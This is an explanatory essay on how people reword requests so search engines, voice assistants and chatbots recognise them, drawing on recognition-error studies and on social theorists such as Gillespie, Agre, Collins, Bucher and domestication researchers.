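# How people adapt their phrasing to machine recognition, from search engines to smart assistants and chatbots

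## What must a machine recognise before it can answer?

Smart speaker users have often had to say "turn on the kitchen sink light" instead of "turn on the light over the sink", presumably because the lamp goes by that name in the system's settings. A Consumer Reports reviewer used these two wordings to show that a newer version of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, no longer needed the more exact one.

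People make small changes to how they phrase or deliver requests when they type into a search engine, speak to a voice assistant (a program such as Alexa or Siri that takes spoken requests, often through a smart speaker in the home) or write to a chatbot (a conversational system that runs on a large language model). They shorten a request, swap one word for another, pronounce a name more carefully or wait until the room is quiet. Any such request, typed or spoken, is a query. Recognition is the system's conversion of the query into something it can act on. An adjustment is a change that a person makes in wording, voice, timing or routine so that recognition succeeds. Which adjustments help depends on what the system has to get right.

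### The stages of a spoken request

Four stages lie between the cook's voice and the lamp, and a failure at any of them can leave the lamp off.

The device first has to detect its wake word, a word or short phrase such as "Alexa" or "OK Google" that makes it start processing speech. A small program on the device continuously checks the microphone signal for it. *Advances in Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (Garai and Samui, 2025) explains that sending every sound in the house to a company's servers instead would use more power and compromise privacy. Designers also have to choose how close a match must be before the device wakes. If the setting is too strict, the device misses people who are calling it, and if it is too loose, the television can wake it. Noise makes the choice harder. In laboratory recordings for *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions* (2025), a detector using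 an unprocessed microphone signal missed 27% of calls when the noise was ten decibels louder than the voice, and 71% when it was fifteen decibels louder. Noise cancellation cut those figures to 0.1% and 2.8%.

Some systems have no wake word but must still detect when someone is addressing them. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) describes software that estimates this from sound alone. The software misclassified about 16% of the speech addressed to it as talk between people, and its rate of false triggers rose from 2.1% to 7.8% when a television was on.

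Next, automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns the speech into text. A typical error is to replace a word with one that sounds similar. In *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues at Amazon (2019) give the example of a request to Alexa for the band Imagine Dragons that was transcribed as "play maj and dragons".

Even when a system transcribes speech perfectly, it still has to match the text to a meaning or an action that it supports. The same Amazon researchers cite a listener who said "don't play this song again skip". A person would have understood this, but Alexa at the time did not act on it correctly, although "thumbs down this song" would have worked.

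Finally, the system has to choose a result, such as a particular lamp, song or street. Errors here can be hard to notice. In one exchange in *An Analysis of Dialogue Repair in Virtual Voice Assistants* (2023), a user asked Google Assistant for directions to a street whose name was unintelligible, and the assistant began giving directions to the user's home. Siri answered another unintelligible request with "I'm not sure I understand", which seemed less helpful but made it clear to the user that something had gone wrong.

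Users often cannot tell which stage failed. Ponnusamy and colleagues describe another request, transcribed as "play a lever". Alexa started "Lever" by The Mavis's, and the user said "stop". The system may have chosen the wrong song, or the transcript may have been wrong and the user wanted "Believer" by Imagine Dragons. Adding the artist's name could fix the first problem and speaking more clearly could fix the second, but the user has to guess which one occurred.

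Logs from a working product give some idea of how common these failures are. In *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026) studied six months of requests to a German-language smartwatch assistant with more than 500 users, most of them between 60 and 90 years old. The watch used no wake word; its microphone opened at a touch or after the watch gave a prompt, such as a reminder to drink. About 6–7% of requests ended in the system's equivalent of "not understood". The researchers removed duplicates and sorted 3,030 of these failures by hand. In 71% of them, the watch had picked up a radio, a television or a conversation in the room when nobody was speaking to it.

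The other 892 are more relevant to how people adjust their phrasing. In 731 of them, about four in five, the user wanted something the watch could do. Some contained transcription errors, such as "Tasten" (buttons) for "Tassen" (cups) in a question about how much coffee the wearer had drunk. In others, the user changed their mind mid-sentence. Many of these requests might have succeeded if the user had repeated them more clearly or reworded them. However, the researchers had to infer users' intentions from transcripts, and their data include only failures that the system detected, so a confident wrong answer, like the directions home, would not appear.

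### How errors multiply

Each stage works on the output of the one before it, so the success rates multiply. Suppose that a device detects its wake word 95% of the time, transcribes 90% of the requests that follow correctly, and matches 90% of the correct transcripts to the right action. Out of 100 requests, 95 get past the wake word, about 86 come through transcription intact, and 77 end as the user intended:

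0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77

Each stage fails at most one time in ten, but together they cause almost one request in four to fail. If choosing a result also succeeds 90% of the time, the overall success rate drops to 69%.

This arithmetic assumes that later stages never repair earlier errors, and sometimes they don't. In a question about ringworm from *VākQA* (2026), a test of spoken factual questions in Telugu, the speech recogniser replaced the name of the disease with a similar-sounding word. The language model answered "fungus" when given the correct text but "heat" when given the faulty transcript. Over the whole test, machine transcripts led to worse answers than correct text on 11.9% of questions and to better ones on 4.8%.

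Other systems do repair recognition errors, and in *Voice-Interactive Surgical Agent for Multimodal Patient Data Control*, Park, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps. Their assistant shows scans and patient records to surgeons during robotic surgery. It detected its wake word, "davinci", in 266 of 300 attempts; in some of the misses, the software transcribed the word as "David" or "dubbing". The researchers then tested 240 commands from transcription onwards. Only 65.8% were processed correctly at every stage, mainly because of transcription errors such as "city" for "CT". After a language model corrected the transcripts, aided by rules the developers had written for such confusions, 89.2% of commands reached the right outcome in one attempt. When the system could also ask for the command again, up to three times, the figure was 95.8%.

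If wake-word misses are independent of later errors, the 89.2% figure implies that about 79% of first calls to this assistant would succeed, which is close to the invented example. The last gain, from 89.2% to 95.8%, depended on the speaker restating the command, so the system worked partly because the user adjusted.

Typing a search or a message to a chatbot removes the need for a wake word and speech recognition, but the system still has to work out what the text means and turn that meaning into a result. In *AnovaX* (2026), a prototype assistant for personal computers, the same function receives typed text and transcribed speech. Some newer models take in sound directly, without a separate transcript, but in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026), four such models all answered spoken questions less accurately than the same questions in writing. The gap varied widely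 by task, and most of it came from one type of logic puzzle.

### Three designs and the wording they reward

The step from text to a meaning is where systems differ most, and it largely determines what sort of wording pays off.

A search engine in its simplest form matches keywords. It keeps an index of the words on each page, looks up the words of the query and ranks the pages that contain them, partly by how other sites link to them. People therefore get better results if they guess the words used on the page they hope to find. Google's search help still recommends typing "headache" rather than "my head hurts", because medical sites use the former. Google's current engine handles more variation than a pure keyword matcher. It corrects spelling, ignores capital letters and can return a page about running shoes for the query "jogging shoes". Even so, the same help page counts search terms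 among the most important factors in finding results.

Older voice assistants mostly match each request to an entry on a fixed list of commands, which developers call intents. *Adaptive and Gamified Learning Paths with Polyglot and .NET Interactive* (2023) describes how Alexa developers supply sample phrases for each intent, which the system uses to match new requests to intents. "Play despicable me" becomes an instruction to play music, with "despicable me" filling the slot for the album name. People get better results by staying close to the sample phrases, asking for one thing at a time and using the registered names of things. Amazon conceded in 2023 that Alexa's users still had to remember specific phrases and device names, and sometimes repeat themselves.

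A fixed list also means that some requests will fail however they are worded. In the logs that Schneider and colleagues collected, one smartwatch user asked for a song by Roger Whittaker. The watch had no music function, so no phrasing would have worked, but someone who hears only that the system has not understood may well reword the request a few times.

The third design generates an answer with a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce language. The query must contain the relevant information, but it does not need to contain a page's exact words or resemble a sample phrase. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* by altering arithmetic, programming and multiple-choice questions in controlled ways and comparing the answers with those to the original questions.

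| Change to the question | Average relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Compressed into a terse version | −24.1% |
| Reworded as casual speech | −7.4% |
| Typing errors (average of six kinds) | −3.0% |
| Function words such as "the" dropped | −0.2% |

The telegraphic style of a search query, with its missing articles and prepositions, barely reduced accuracy by itself. Heavy compression reduced it a lot, partly because it sometimes changed the question's meaning. When the researchers kept only the questions whose meaning was unchanged, the loss was 14.9%, still the largest of any change tested. They argue that accuracy depends on how much of the original question survives, so extra words do little harm, while lost or altered words do more. On multiple-choice questions, where the possible answers are already given, they found no difference between spoken-style and typed-style changes.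 All five models were small open ones, and software rather than people altered the questions, so the ranking of the changes probably applies to large commercial chatbots better than the exact percentages do.

Current products combine these designs. In Alexa+, the version the Consumer Reports reviewer tried, language models interpret the request and pass it to what Amazon (2025) calls "experts", groups of systems and instructions that each carry out one type of task. *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (All Things Distributed, 2025) describes the change as a move away from "explicit command patterns". The cook can now describe the lamp by its position, but the lamp still has to be connected, and one of these experts has to be able to switch it on.

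Fortune (2025) reported that Panos Panay, who runs Amazon's devices business, told an audience that users no longer have to pronounce everything perfectly. Google's *Gemini for Home* announcement, from October 2025, says that people had for years spoken to their homes in "rigid, specific commands", and that they can now ask for a song by describing the plot of the film it comes from. Both companies are describing products they sell, and the reviewer's lamp is one person's experience. Users also still need the wake word. In Google's example of a conversation about a dishwasher that won't drain, both the first question and the follow-up open with "Hey Google". Users can leave the phrase out after the first call only if they switch to Gemini Live, a separate conversation mode.

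### Askers, publishers and evaders

People also shape their words for machines when they are not asking for anything, as publishers do when they want their pages to be found. The owner of a medical site has good reason to put "headache" in a page title because patients type that word into search engines. Google in turn advises patients to type it because medical sites use it, so publishers and searchers are adjusting to each other through the search engine.

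An evader wants to avoid detection. For example, social media users get past automated moderation with algospeak, coded wording such as "unalive" for "kill". The evader needs human readers to understand the wording and the machine to fail to recognise it, which is the reverse of what the cook needs.

From here on, "adjustment" means what askers do to get an answer, and publishers and evaders serve as comparisons. An asker usually sees the result within seconds and can try again with a few more words. The communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie, who wrote in 2014 of people turning to face algorithms, was describing a wider group that included publishers preparing their content in advance.

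## What did Gillespie mean by turning to face the algorithm?

Gillespie set out the idea in "The Relevance of Algorithms", a chapter of the 2014 collection *Media Technologies*. He applied the term "algorithms" to the procedures that search engines, social networks and similar services use to pick what is relevant from a mass of material. One procedure counts how often a page contains the search term. Another, Google's PageRank, gives extra weight to links from sites that have themselves attracted many links. Gillespie treats each procedure as a theory of relevance that somebody has turned into a calculation. Anyone who knows the procedure, or thinks they do, can act on it, and the chapter's section "Entanglement with Practice" discusses what happens when they do.

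### The loop between people and the algorithm

Gillespie prefers to speak of people's "entanglement" with algorithms rather than the "effect" algorithms have on them, and describes a "recursive loop" in which the algorithm's calculations and people's own calculations respond to each other. Talk of effects suggests a fixed cause acting on people who merely receive it. But a company that sells an information service needs people to build it into their habits, and if they refuse, the algorithm fails, however well it calculates. Companies also revise their algorithms, and the people using a service change, as does what they use it for.

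Gillespie's example is Flickr, the photo-sharing site. Its search algorithm can only search the photographs that members post, so its designers had to build it around what photographers choose to shoot and share. Gillespie argues that those choices are already a kind of calculation, because habit, history and social convention all influence what people decide is worth photographing. The designers also had to consider cost, efficiency, the law and the company's business. Meanwhile, the membership changed as the site grew, introduced tiered pricing and became part of Yahoo.

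Flickr's members also influence its search, because many of them want strangers to find their pictures. Some are professionals looking for work, some are hobbyists looking for company, and others are proud of what they have made, so they all have a reason to notice which pictures the search favours. As an invented example, suppose the search handled sunsets better than abstract shots. A photographer who noticed might take more sunsets, or at least compose with a familiar category in mind. The archive would then hold more sunsets, and the designers would have to build the next version of the search around it. Gillespie compares the photographers to screenwriters, who write within genres because Hollywood thinks in genres.

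Gillespie says only that the algorithm "may induce subtle reorientations" in what photographers do. His Flickr passage describes how such a loop could work, but he gives no counts of photographs before and after a change to the search, so the passage does not show whether the loop changed anyone's pictures.

### Hashtags, brand names and "Britny Speers"

Gillespie calls people and content that have adapted in this way "algorithmically recognizable". The clearest case is search engine optimisation, the business of getting websites to the top of search results. He regards its professionals as the most advanced practitioners of something that nearly everyone who posts online does to some extent.

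Hashtags, which users invented and Twitter later adopted, are an everyday example. Adding one joins the post to a conversation and also labels it so that Twitter's search can sort and distribute it. Teenagers put unrelated brand names in their Facebook updates, hoping the site would show the updates to more of their friends. On Napster, the music-sharing service, people slightly misspelt artists' names, as in "Britny Speers", so that other users could find the recordings but the record industry's software could not.

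The Napster users were evaders, as defined in the previous section. Gillespie puts them alongside the publishers because both start from a guess about what a machine will pick up. A listener who wanted the song presumably had to type the misspelling too, and so was an asker.

Gillespie asks whether this is gaming the system or a basic way in which people orient themselves towards whatever medium might carry their words. He leans towards the second answer, because people have long done something similar with the press. Those who want news coverage time their press releases to make the evening broadcast, or supply television stations with ready-made video, and few would call that cheating. He describes them as "turning to face the medium that may amplify them", and says people now gain a similar benefit "by turning to face these algorithms".

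That last phrase is the source of the image. The looser version, "turning towards the algorithm", probably blends it with Gillespie's description, in the same passage, of content producers who "orient themselves toward algorithms". The difference is slight, but the original wording preserves the comparison between facing an algorithm and facing a camera, both of which people do to reach those on the other side.

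The press officer has an advantage because everyone in the trade knows when the evening news goes out, whereas companies keep most of their ranking criteria secret. Gillespie asks who is best placed to work those criteria out. Optimisers and spammers have no special access to the code, but they have become skilled at testing it and inferring the rules. Advertisers and some outside developers get a partial view under contract. Most other people have a vague and sometimes mistaken idea of how the system works. He mentions Twitter users who retweet the same message repeatedly to try to make it trend, which misunderstands what Twitter's algorithm measures. He considers such insight a form of power because it helps determine who gets heard.

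### How far he takes the claim

People also adapt the tools to their own purposes. Gillespie borrows the idea of domestication, in which households fit a new technology into their routines and give it their own meaning. His examples include iPhone owners who swapped tips for getting Siri's funniest replies, and who then complained together about its answers on political controversies. Facebook users protested when the company changed their news feed, while continuing to post.

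Users' freedom is limited, though, because the company still owns the algorithm and can change it overnight without changing how the search box looks. Search companies also test different versions on different groups of users to see which performs better, so a trick that works for one person may fail for another. Gillespie thinks this leaves people with a lingering uncertainty that makes it hard for them to treat the tools as their own.

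His other reservation is that a change in worldview is "substantially more difficult to document" than a change in practice. He does think it plausible that people who live with an algorithm come to share its priorities, and he cites Taina Bucher's argument that Facebook's ranking encourages its users to participate more. Researchers can count the hashtags people add to posts, and they can see from a query log that someone now asks for the weather in two words. Neither record shows whether those people have also changed what they find worth saying or how they think about the weather.

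### The senator's search results

Gillespie's 2014 chapter uses a series of short examples. His *Algorithmically recognizable* (2017) covers one example at length, a fight over the name of a US senator.

In 2003 Senator Rick Santorum compared homosexuality to adultery, polygamy and incest in an interview with the Associated Press. Dan Savage, a sex columnist, asked his readers to suggest a sexual meaning for the word "santorum". They sent more than 3,000 suggestions and voted for a definition that referred to a by-product of anal sex. Savage put the definition on a website and included the senator's name in the page's hidden tags. Bloggers, fans and journalists linked to the site, and Google's algorithm treated links with "Santorum" as their text as a sign that the page was a good result for that word. The site soon became Google's top result for the senator's name and stayed there for most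 of a decade.

Pranksters had done something similar to George W. Bush by linking the phrase "miserable failure" to his official biography. That joke reached only people who knew to search for the phrase, while Savage's campaign reached everyone who looked up Santorum, including voters who had never heard of his column.

When Santorum ran for president, he asked Google to remove the site. Google refused in September 2011, saying that its results reflected what was on the web. A spokesman added that some people evidently found the page the best answer to their question, because they clicked on it or linked to it. Gillespie sees this as the purest form of the loop, in which people clicked on the site because it ranked first, and their clicks then justified its ranking. Late-night comedians set off new rounds of searches whenever they mentioned it. Some of Savage's supporters searched for the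 name just to see the result come up, and each click gave Google further evidence that the page was relevant.

In February 2012, the site dropped off Google's first page. Google had just announced 40 changes to its algorithm. A company representative told the search journalist Danny Sullivan that the cause was a change to SafeSearch, the filter for adult material. Others suspected that Google had become better at spotting official pages, or that its spam filters had caught the site. None of these theories fits all the facts. If SafeSearch were the cause, for instance, it should also have caught Urban Dictionary, but that site's entry for the word, which repeated Savage's definition, had moved up to first place and dropped only later.

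Gillespie doubts that Google targeted Savage's site, and he thinks the episode matters more if it did not. A general rule that favours official pages, or that keeps adult content out of ordinary searches, reflects a view of what good public debate looks like. Such a rule may have pushed political satire down the results without anyone at Google intending it. No one outside the company could establish the cause, so the case is much better evidence of what publishers do than of how the algorithm ranked them.

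The later account also extends the 2014 idea by arguing that being recognizable means imitating. Google's algorithm counts links and clicks as though they were spontaneous signs of a page's worth, so anyone who wants a high rank has to produce something that looks like those signs, while rivals do the same. Gillespie also gives a firmer answer to the question about gaming the system, calling the line between genuine popularity and coordinated effort a false one because activists, companies and writers all ask their followers to pass things on. Yet a search engine has to draw the line somewhere, or spam will fill its results. He describes the distinction as "arbitrary but conventional", and deciding where it falls is a large part of the search engine's power.

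Gillespie adds that people's theories of how an algorithm works are often improvised, out of date or wrong, but their tactics still show how they imagine the system and how they think it should behave. The way people adjust to a machine is therefore good evidence of what they believe about it, but weaker evidence of what it requires.

### From being seen to being understood

Nearly everyone in these examples wants an audience, as Gillespie openly acknowledges in the 2017 article. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann had complained that people arguing about search engines forgot the user, whom the engine serves as a kind of adviser. Gillespie makes a similar complaint about the neglect of people who supply the information. He mostly leaves the person typing the query in the background, as a source of clicks.

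Applying Gillespie's idea to people making requests of machines extends it and changes what "recognizable" means. A search engine can process every word on a page correctly and still rank it four-hundredth, which is a failure for the page's owner. A cook who asks a smart assistant to turn on the light over the sink only needs the assistant to understand the request and act on it.

Alexis Lloyd, then creative director of the New York Times's research and development lab, wrote about askers in similar terms at almost the same time as Gillespie. In *In the Loop*, published in April 2014, she described people who mispronounced a friend's name to get their phone to call the friend, overenunciated, or put on a different accent. She called this adaptation and distinguished it from negotiation, such as installing a browser extension to see and limit who is tracking you, and from antagonism, such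 as using make-up and hairstyles to defeat facial recognition. She considered adaptation a form of compliance by people who understand how a system listens, and wondered whether half of us would end up with Google accents and the other half with Apple accents. Her essay offers observations without data and doesn't refer to Gillespie, but it shows that the behaviour was familiar enough by 2014 for a designer to name it.

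People making requests of a machine have to guess which wording works, much as website owners have to guess what Google rewards. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026), a nine-month study of one adult with Down syndrome using the assistant at home, found that Alexa still depended on specific wordings. Users can also guess wrongly, like the people who kept retweeting, and may go on rewording a request for something the system cannot do.

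People asking a system for something can try again at once, so they often start with ordinary wording and change it only after the system fails. This is closer to repairing a conversation than to anticipating an algorithm. Gillespie's description fits better once the new wording has become a habit and the person says "kitchen sink light" the first time without thinking about it.

Unequal insight also carries over, in a different form. A company can pay an optimiser to study Google, while a person asking a question has help pages, tips from friends and trial and error. Knowing the right words may also not be enough. In the Down syndrome study, Alexa worked less well with speech that departed from the norm, and choosing different words would not have solved that.

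People who enter queries also influence the algorithm, usually without meaning to, whereas a publisher would gladly do so on purpose. In Culture Digitally's *Algorithm [draft] [#digitalkeywords]*, a 2014 essay on the word "algorithm", Gillespie explains that designers train such systems partly on past behaviour, such as which result many people chose after a given query. Someone who types "headache" and clicks on a medical site leaves a small piece of evidence that the two belong together.

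The competition in Savage's case does not carry over to the cook's. Only one page can be the top result for a senator's name, so Savage's success pushed the senator's own site down, but the cook can turn on a light without affecting anyone else's. Companies therefore treat publishers and users differently. Google penalises publishers whose tactics it considers excessive, but it publishes advice for searchers on how to word a query, because it wants them to get good answers. Without rivalry, the worry about gaming the system also largely disappears, since it would be odd to accuse someone of manipulating Alexa by using the lamp's registered name.

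Because voice assistant users have no rivals, they could in principle stop adjusting altogether if the assistant became much better at understanding speech. Publishers would still have to outdo one another even if Google became much better at judging pages, so they would look for whatever the new version rewarded. Gillespie's account explains why publishers never finish adapting, but it gives no comparable reason to expect that of askers.

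Askers and publishers also differ in whom they are addressing. The applied linguist Rodney Jones had students describe how they and their classmates think about algorithms, and the answers fell into six metaphors, including the algorithm as audience and the algorithm as oracle (Jones, 2019, *The text is reading you*). The audience metaphor suits a person posting a photograph and the oracle metaphor suits a person with a question, although the same student may do both within a minute. A person consulting an oracle isn't trying to reach other people through it, whereas the press officer was trying to reach viewers through the evening news.

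Askers do compete indirectly in one situation, when they mean different things by the same words. Gillespie touches on this while discussing SafeSearch. Someone who types "toys" might want children's toys or sex toys, and Google has decided that showing sex toys to someone who wants children's toys is the worse mistake. The person who wants sex toys therefore has to add a word.

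## How do other social theories explain the adjustment?

On the first evening with a new smart speaker, someone might follow the wake word with "could you turn on the kitchen light, please?" A few months later, she just says "kitchen light on". She has no audience to win and no rival to outrank, so Gillespie's account of people turning to face algorithms explains only part of the change. Other theorists would attribute it to how designers build systems, the work people do to make up for machines' shortcomings, what users believe about machines, or how households fit new things into daily life.

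Whether she had a good practical reason to drop "please" depends on whether the word ever caused errors. An older assistant that matches requests to sample phrases might have failed to match the longer sentence. Language models seem to lose little accuracy when a question contains extra words, as Hu and colleagues argued from the tests described earlier.

### Grammars of action

The computer scientist Philip Agre would start his explanation with the designers. His *Surveillance and capture* (1994) contrasts two ways of thinking about privacy. The familiar one, surveillance, comes from experience of secret police and uses visual metaphors such as Big Brother watching. The other, which he calls capture, uses metaphors from language and comes from ordinary computing practice, in which organisations rearrange what people do so that computers can track it in real time. Agre calls a set of actions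 that a computer can follow in this way a "grammar of action". Capture works by changing people's behaviour, which secret police would prefer to leave undisturbed.

In *Changing Places* (2001), Agre breaks the process into five stages, which a lending library can illustrate. First, an analyst reduces the library's work to a few entities, such as patrons and books, and a few actions, such as checking a book out, returning it and declaring it missing. Second, the analyst writes a grammar, in the sense used in formal language theory, that can generate every permitted sequence of those actions. Third, the library gets people to follow the grammar, for instance by putting a theft detector and a guard near the door to stop them leaving with books they haven't checked out. Fourth, bar codes and scanners record each step. Fifth, the records accumulate, and the library can use them for giving advice,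 quality control, marketing or surveillance.

A smart speaker fits this description fairly well. Its designers divided domestic life into devices and things to do with them, and decided that a command should give the wake word, then the action, then the name of the device. No person enforces this order, but a lamp stays off unless the software can parse the request. People also find new uses for the records. The philosophers Olya Kudina and Mark Coeckelbergh, in *Alexa, define empowerment* (2021), drew on interviews with eight American users of voice assistants. One user knew of parents who had read Alexa's log and discovered that their children were asking it for every homework answer.

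On Agre's account, the designers changed how the woman with the kitchen light speaks by building a system whose grammar doesn't include courtesy. He writes that people are "somehow induced or obligated" to act in ways the system can parse. A library can obligate readers by stopping them at the door, but a speaker can only induce its owner, who can get up and press the switch instead.

Agre thinks the arrangement makes extra work for people, even where they accept it. They may have to fill in forms, swipe cards or stick to a controlled vocabulary, and the effort can slow down the work the system was supposed to help with. Designers can make a system do more by imposing more structure, but people then have to supply that structure.

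One of Agre's examples comes close to the woman's situation. Some researchers built a public display that used a camera to detect passers-by glancing at it, and treated a glance as a sign of interest in the current topic. The researchers imposed no grammar, but people wanted clearer cues about which movements the display recognised so that they could control it. Agre argues that the logic of capture begins when users realise that the system is responding to their heads. People adapt without being told to once they notice what works, although the only evidence here is the designers' informal experience with their own display.

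If the smart speaker handled polite requests as reliably as curt ones and she still dropped the "please", this explanation would be hard to defend. The grammar would have accepted the word, so it could not be what made her leave it out.

### Covering for the machine

Agre presents capture as designers' answer to a problem he takes partly from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. People in a room work out together, moment by moment, that the small talk is over and the meeting has begun. A device that cannot take part in this cannot detect when the meeting starts, so designers restructure the meeting to make its start detectable.

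For *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman studied people in the 1980s using a photocopier with a built-in help system, which its makers intended to be intelligent and interactive. The system worked from a plan of what the user was trying to do, and it could detect only a few events, such as a button press. When users strayed from the plan, it still showed the next instructions, which they tried to interpret as replies to what they had just done. Suchman concluded that the machine's insensitivity to circumstances was both a resource for its designers and a fundamental limitation. They could build it because it responded to so little of what was going on around it, but this left users to notice when things had gone wrong and work out why.

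The sociologist Harry Collins argued more broadly in *Artificial Experts* (1990) that machines often seem competent because people quietly supply what they lack. A pocket calculator will convert a height of 69 inches into 175.26 centimetres, but it takes a person to know that nobody gives their height to a tenth of a millimetre. People prepare the input, tidy up the output and overlook the silly results, but credit the calculator with doing the sum.

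Collins also argued that machines can take over activities that people already perform in a machine-like way. With the philosopher Martin Kusch, he later distinguished actions that people try to perform the same way every time, such as a military salute, from actions whose form depends on the social situation, such as greeting a friend. Someone who greeted every friend in the same words would soon seem odd.

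This distinction fits the kitchen light example rather well. Between people, "could you" and "please" acknowledge that the other person may be busy or may mind, and people vary these phrases according to whom they are asking and how big the favour is. The smart speaker is never busy. By saying "kitchen light on" the same way every night, the woman has turned something like a greeting into something like a salute, which the machine can handle. The machine gets the credit even though she is the one who changed.

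If she is covering for the machine's failures, the failures should come before she changes her phrasing. A log in which "please" disappeared after weeks of faultless service would suggest another cause. Collins's general claim would be weaker if a machine could handle unprepared requests from strangers without anyone rewording, repeating or overlooking anything. He would expect cases like the surgical assistant described earlier, which reached its best score only when speakers could restate a command. An assistant that lets people describe a lamp by its position makes his claim a little harder to defend.

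### What users believe

Agre's and Collins's explanations work even if the woman has no opinion about how her speaker works. The media scholar Taina Bucher, by contrast, starts with such opinions. In *The algorithmic imaginary* (2016), she uses the title term for people's ideas about what algorithms are, what they should be and how they function, and for what those ideas make possible.

Over nine months, she searched Twitter for remarks about Facebook's algorithm. She wrote to 47 of the people who made them, and the 25 who agreed to take part answered her questions by email. One was Michael, a musician, who believed that a post would sink if it drew no response within ten minutes. So when he released an album, he announced it on what he thought was the best day of the week and included phrases like "wow!" and "this is amazing!" The announcement brought 35 plays and no downloads. Another,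 Lucas, went out of his way to like and comment on his friends' posts because he thought this would show them to more people.

Michael's theory may have been wrong, but it still changed how he wrote. Bucher adds that Facebook's algorithm learns from what people do on the site, so their beliefs can alter the algorithm too. Her argument is reasonable, but she did not measure the effect.

Researchers call everyday explanations of this kind folk theories. *Algorithmic resistance* (Velkova and Kaun, 2019) quotes Eslami and colleagues, who describe how a user and a system train each other. In their description, a person trains Facebook's news feed by clicking "like", and the feed trains the person by spreading some posts and not others.

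Everybody in Bucher's study had noticed the algorithm enough to complain or wonder about it in public, so they are poor evidence of what most users think. She cites two studies that point in different directions. In one, 62.5% of 40 Facebook users did not know that the site selected what appeared in their feeds. In the other, 75% of 464 people surveyed did not think they were seeing everything their friends posted. People who don't know that a feed is selected can hardly be adapting to the selection, whereas smart speaker owners at least know that they are talking to a machine.

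The linguist Rodney Jones, whose students described algorithms as audiences and oracles, thinks Bucher's approach leaves something out. It deals with the moods and feelings that algorithms produce, but Jones also wants to know how people reason from what an algorithm does to what they should do next. He compares this with ordinary conversation, in which people work out what someone means partly from what sort of person they take them to be. His students' other metaphors include the algorithm as agent, as authority and as adversary, and these came with different tactics:

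- A student who thought of Spotify as an agent with wants of its own gave up Ed Sheeran and played Jay Z, to stop it from recommending "white guys with acoustic guitars".
- Another described a friend who preferred one dating site to its rival because an algorithm did the matching there, and who trusted it over her own judgement.
- Those who saw an adversary swapped tips for defeating Turnitin, the software that universities use to detect plagiarism, such as replacing keywords with synonyms.

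Taking Turnitin as an audience led to something much milder. One student said they paraphrased more and quoted less because Turnitin "likes paraphrases better".

Companies have occasionally changed their systems to suit users' folk theories. Some Spotify users, including one of Jones's participants, suspected that shuffle was not random because it played several songs by the same artist close together. Such complaints led Spotify to adopt a less random method that spaced the artists out, which seemed more random to users.

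On a belief account, the woman drops "please" because she thinks of the speaker as a device that picks out keywords, and she would keep the word if she thought of the speaker as somebody. A young woman whom Kudina and Coeckelbergh call Keira said that her grandparents suddenly became very polite when they spoke to Alexa. This is one family's story, and nobody seems to have asked the grandparents why. Still, their politeness is hard to explain if design alone causes curtness, since they presumably used the same system, with the same grammar, as Keira.

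A simple test would be to tell the woman that "please" makes no difference to recognition. If she believed this and still left the word out, her theory of the machine was not the cause. Jones gives another reason for caution when he notes that people's views of algorithms change with the situation. One student was content with the matches a dating site offered in Hong Kong, but called its algorithm "out-of-whack" when it produced less attractive people during a trip to Canada. Jones suspects that people may grant an algorithm authority to handle a particular situation, more than out of settled belief. If so, interviews will make people's theories look tidier and more influential than they are.

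### Taming the speaker

Roger Silverstone and his colleagues developed domestication theory in the early 1990s to explain how televisions and other media became part of home life. A household acquires the new thing, finds a place for it, fits it into the daily timetable and uses it to show outsiders what sort of household it is. The theory compares this process to taming an animal. Habscheid, Hector and colleagues explain in *Voice Assistants in Private Homes* (2025) that the theory treats a new medium as foreign and wild, which at first disturbs people's trust that their home and their lives will go on as before. The disturbance largely fades as the medium becomes part of everyday rituals.

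In this theory, the household mostly adapts the technology to itself, but its own routines change too. Joanne, an interviewee of Kudina and Coeckelbergh, said her family sat in the dark one day while Alexa was restarting. They had got so used to asking for the lights that they had stopped using the switch and no longer remembered where it was.

Television collected little information about its viewers, whereas Netflix uses its users' data to turn them into better customers. The users, in turn, fit its recommendations into their lives. Ignacio Siles and colleagues, who studied Netflix users in Costa Rica, therefore described the relationship as "mutual domestication". Habscheid and colleagues make a related point about smart speakers, which bring the outside world into the household and send data about the household out. They attribute much of this flow of data to "cooperation without consensus",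 which means that people can work together without agreeing on what the work is for. They trace the concept to the sociologist Susan Leigh Star. A user may only want a light turned on, while the company wants a lasting customer and recordings that it can use to improve its software. Each request serves both purposes, even if the user has not thought about the company's.

On this view, she said "please" in the weeks when the smart speaker was still something of a guest. It has since become a household fixture, and people are rarely polite to fixtures. Other people in the home may also affect politeness. Recordings made in German homes showed that polite remarks after an assistant's answer were often meant for the people in the room. That finding applies only loosely to her "please", which was part of the request, but someone who lives alone might drop the word sooner.

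Timing and setting would again provide a test. If strangers in a laboratory became curt within ten minutes, domestication could not be the reason, because they would have had no household and no time to form a routine. But a researcher can describe almost any outcome at home as domestication, whether the family stays polite, turns curt or stops using the speaker. Habscheid and colleagues partly avoid this problem by allowing that domestication can fail when a device remains so clumsy that people get no benefit from it however hard they try. The mutual version is easier to test because it requires the system to change as well. If people adapted to an assistant that had a fixed list of commands and learned nothing from them, the domestication would be one-way.

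Kudina and Coeckelbergh say that domestication researchers wait until a device is in the home and then look at how large groups adopt it. Their own work examines how individuals' values change, including during the period when a technology exists only as promises and worries. The woman, for example, might have decided to be brisk with machines before she started using the device.

### Did anyone make her do it?

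Agre's vocabulary suggests that somebody imposed the new wording, while Jones's students seem to choose their tactics. Kudina and Coeckelbergh support both views. They write that a voice assistant exercises power over its users by making them adapt to "her" language, and that such devices invite curt commands. Yet they also compare life with a voice assistant to a dance and conclude that technologies are "not the leading partner". Eight interviews can show that people improvise, but they cannot establish whether the user or the technology leads.

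More usefully, the same paper distinguishes users who unplug the device on impulse from those who do so after thinking about what privacy in their home means to them. Kudina and Coeckelbergh think only the considered decision counts as taking power back. By that standard, the woman has not exactly chosen to say "kitchen light on". She drifted into saying it, although nobody compelled her, and Agre's word "induced" describes her case well enough.

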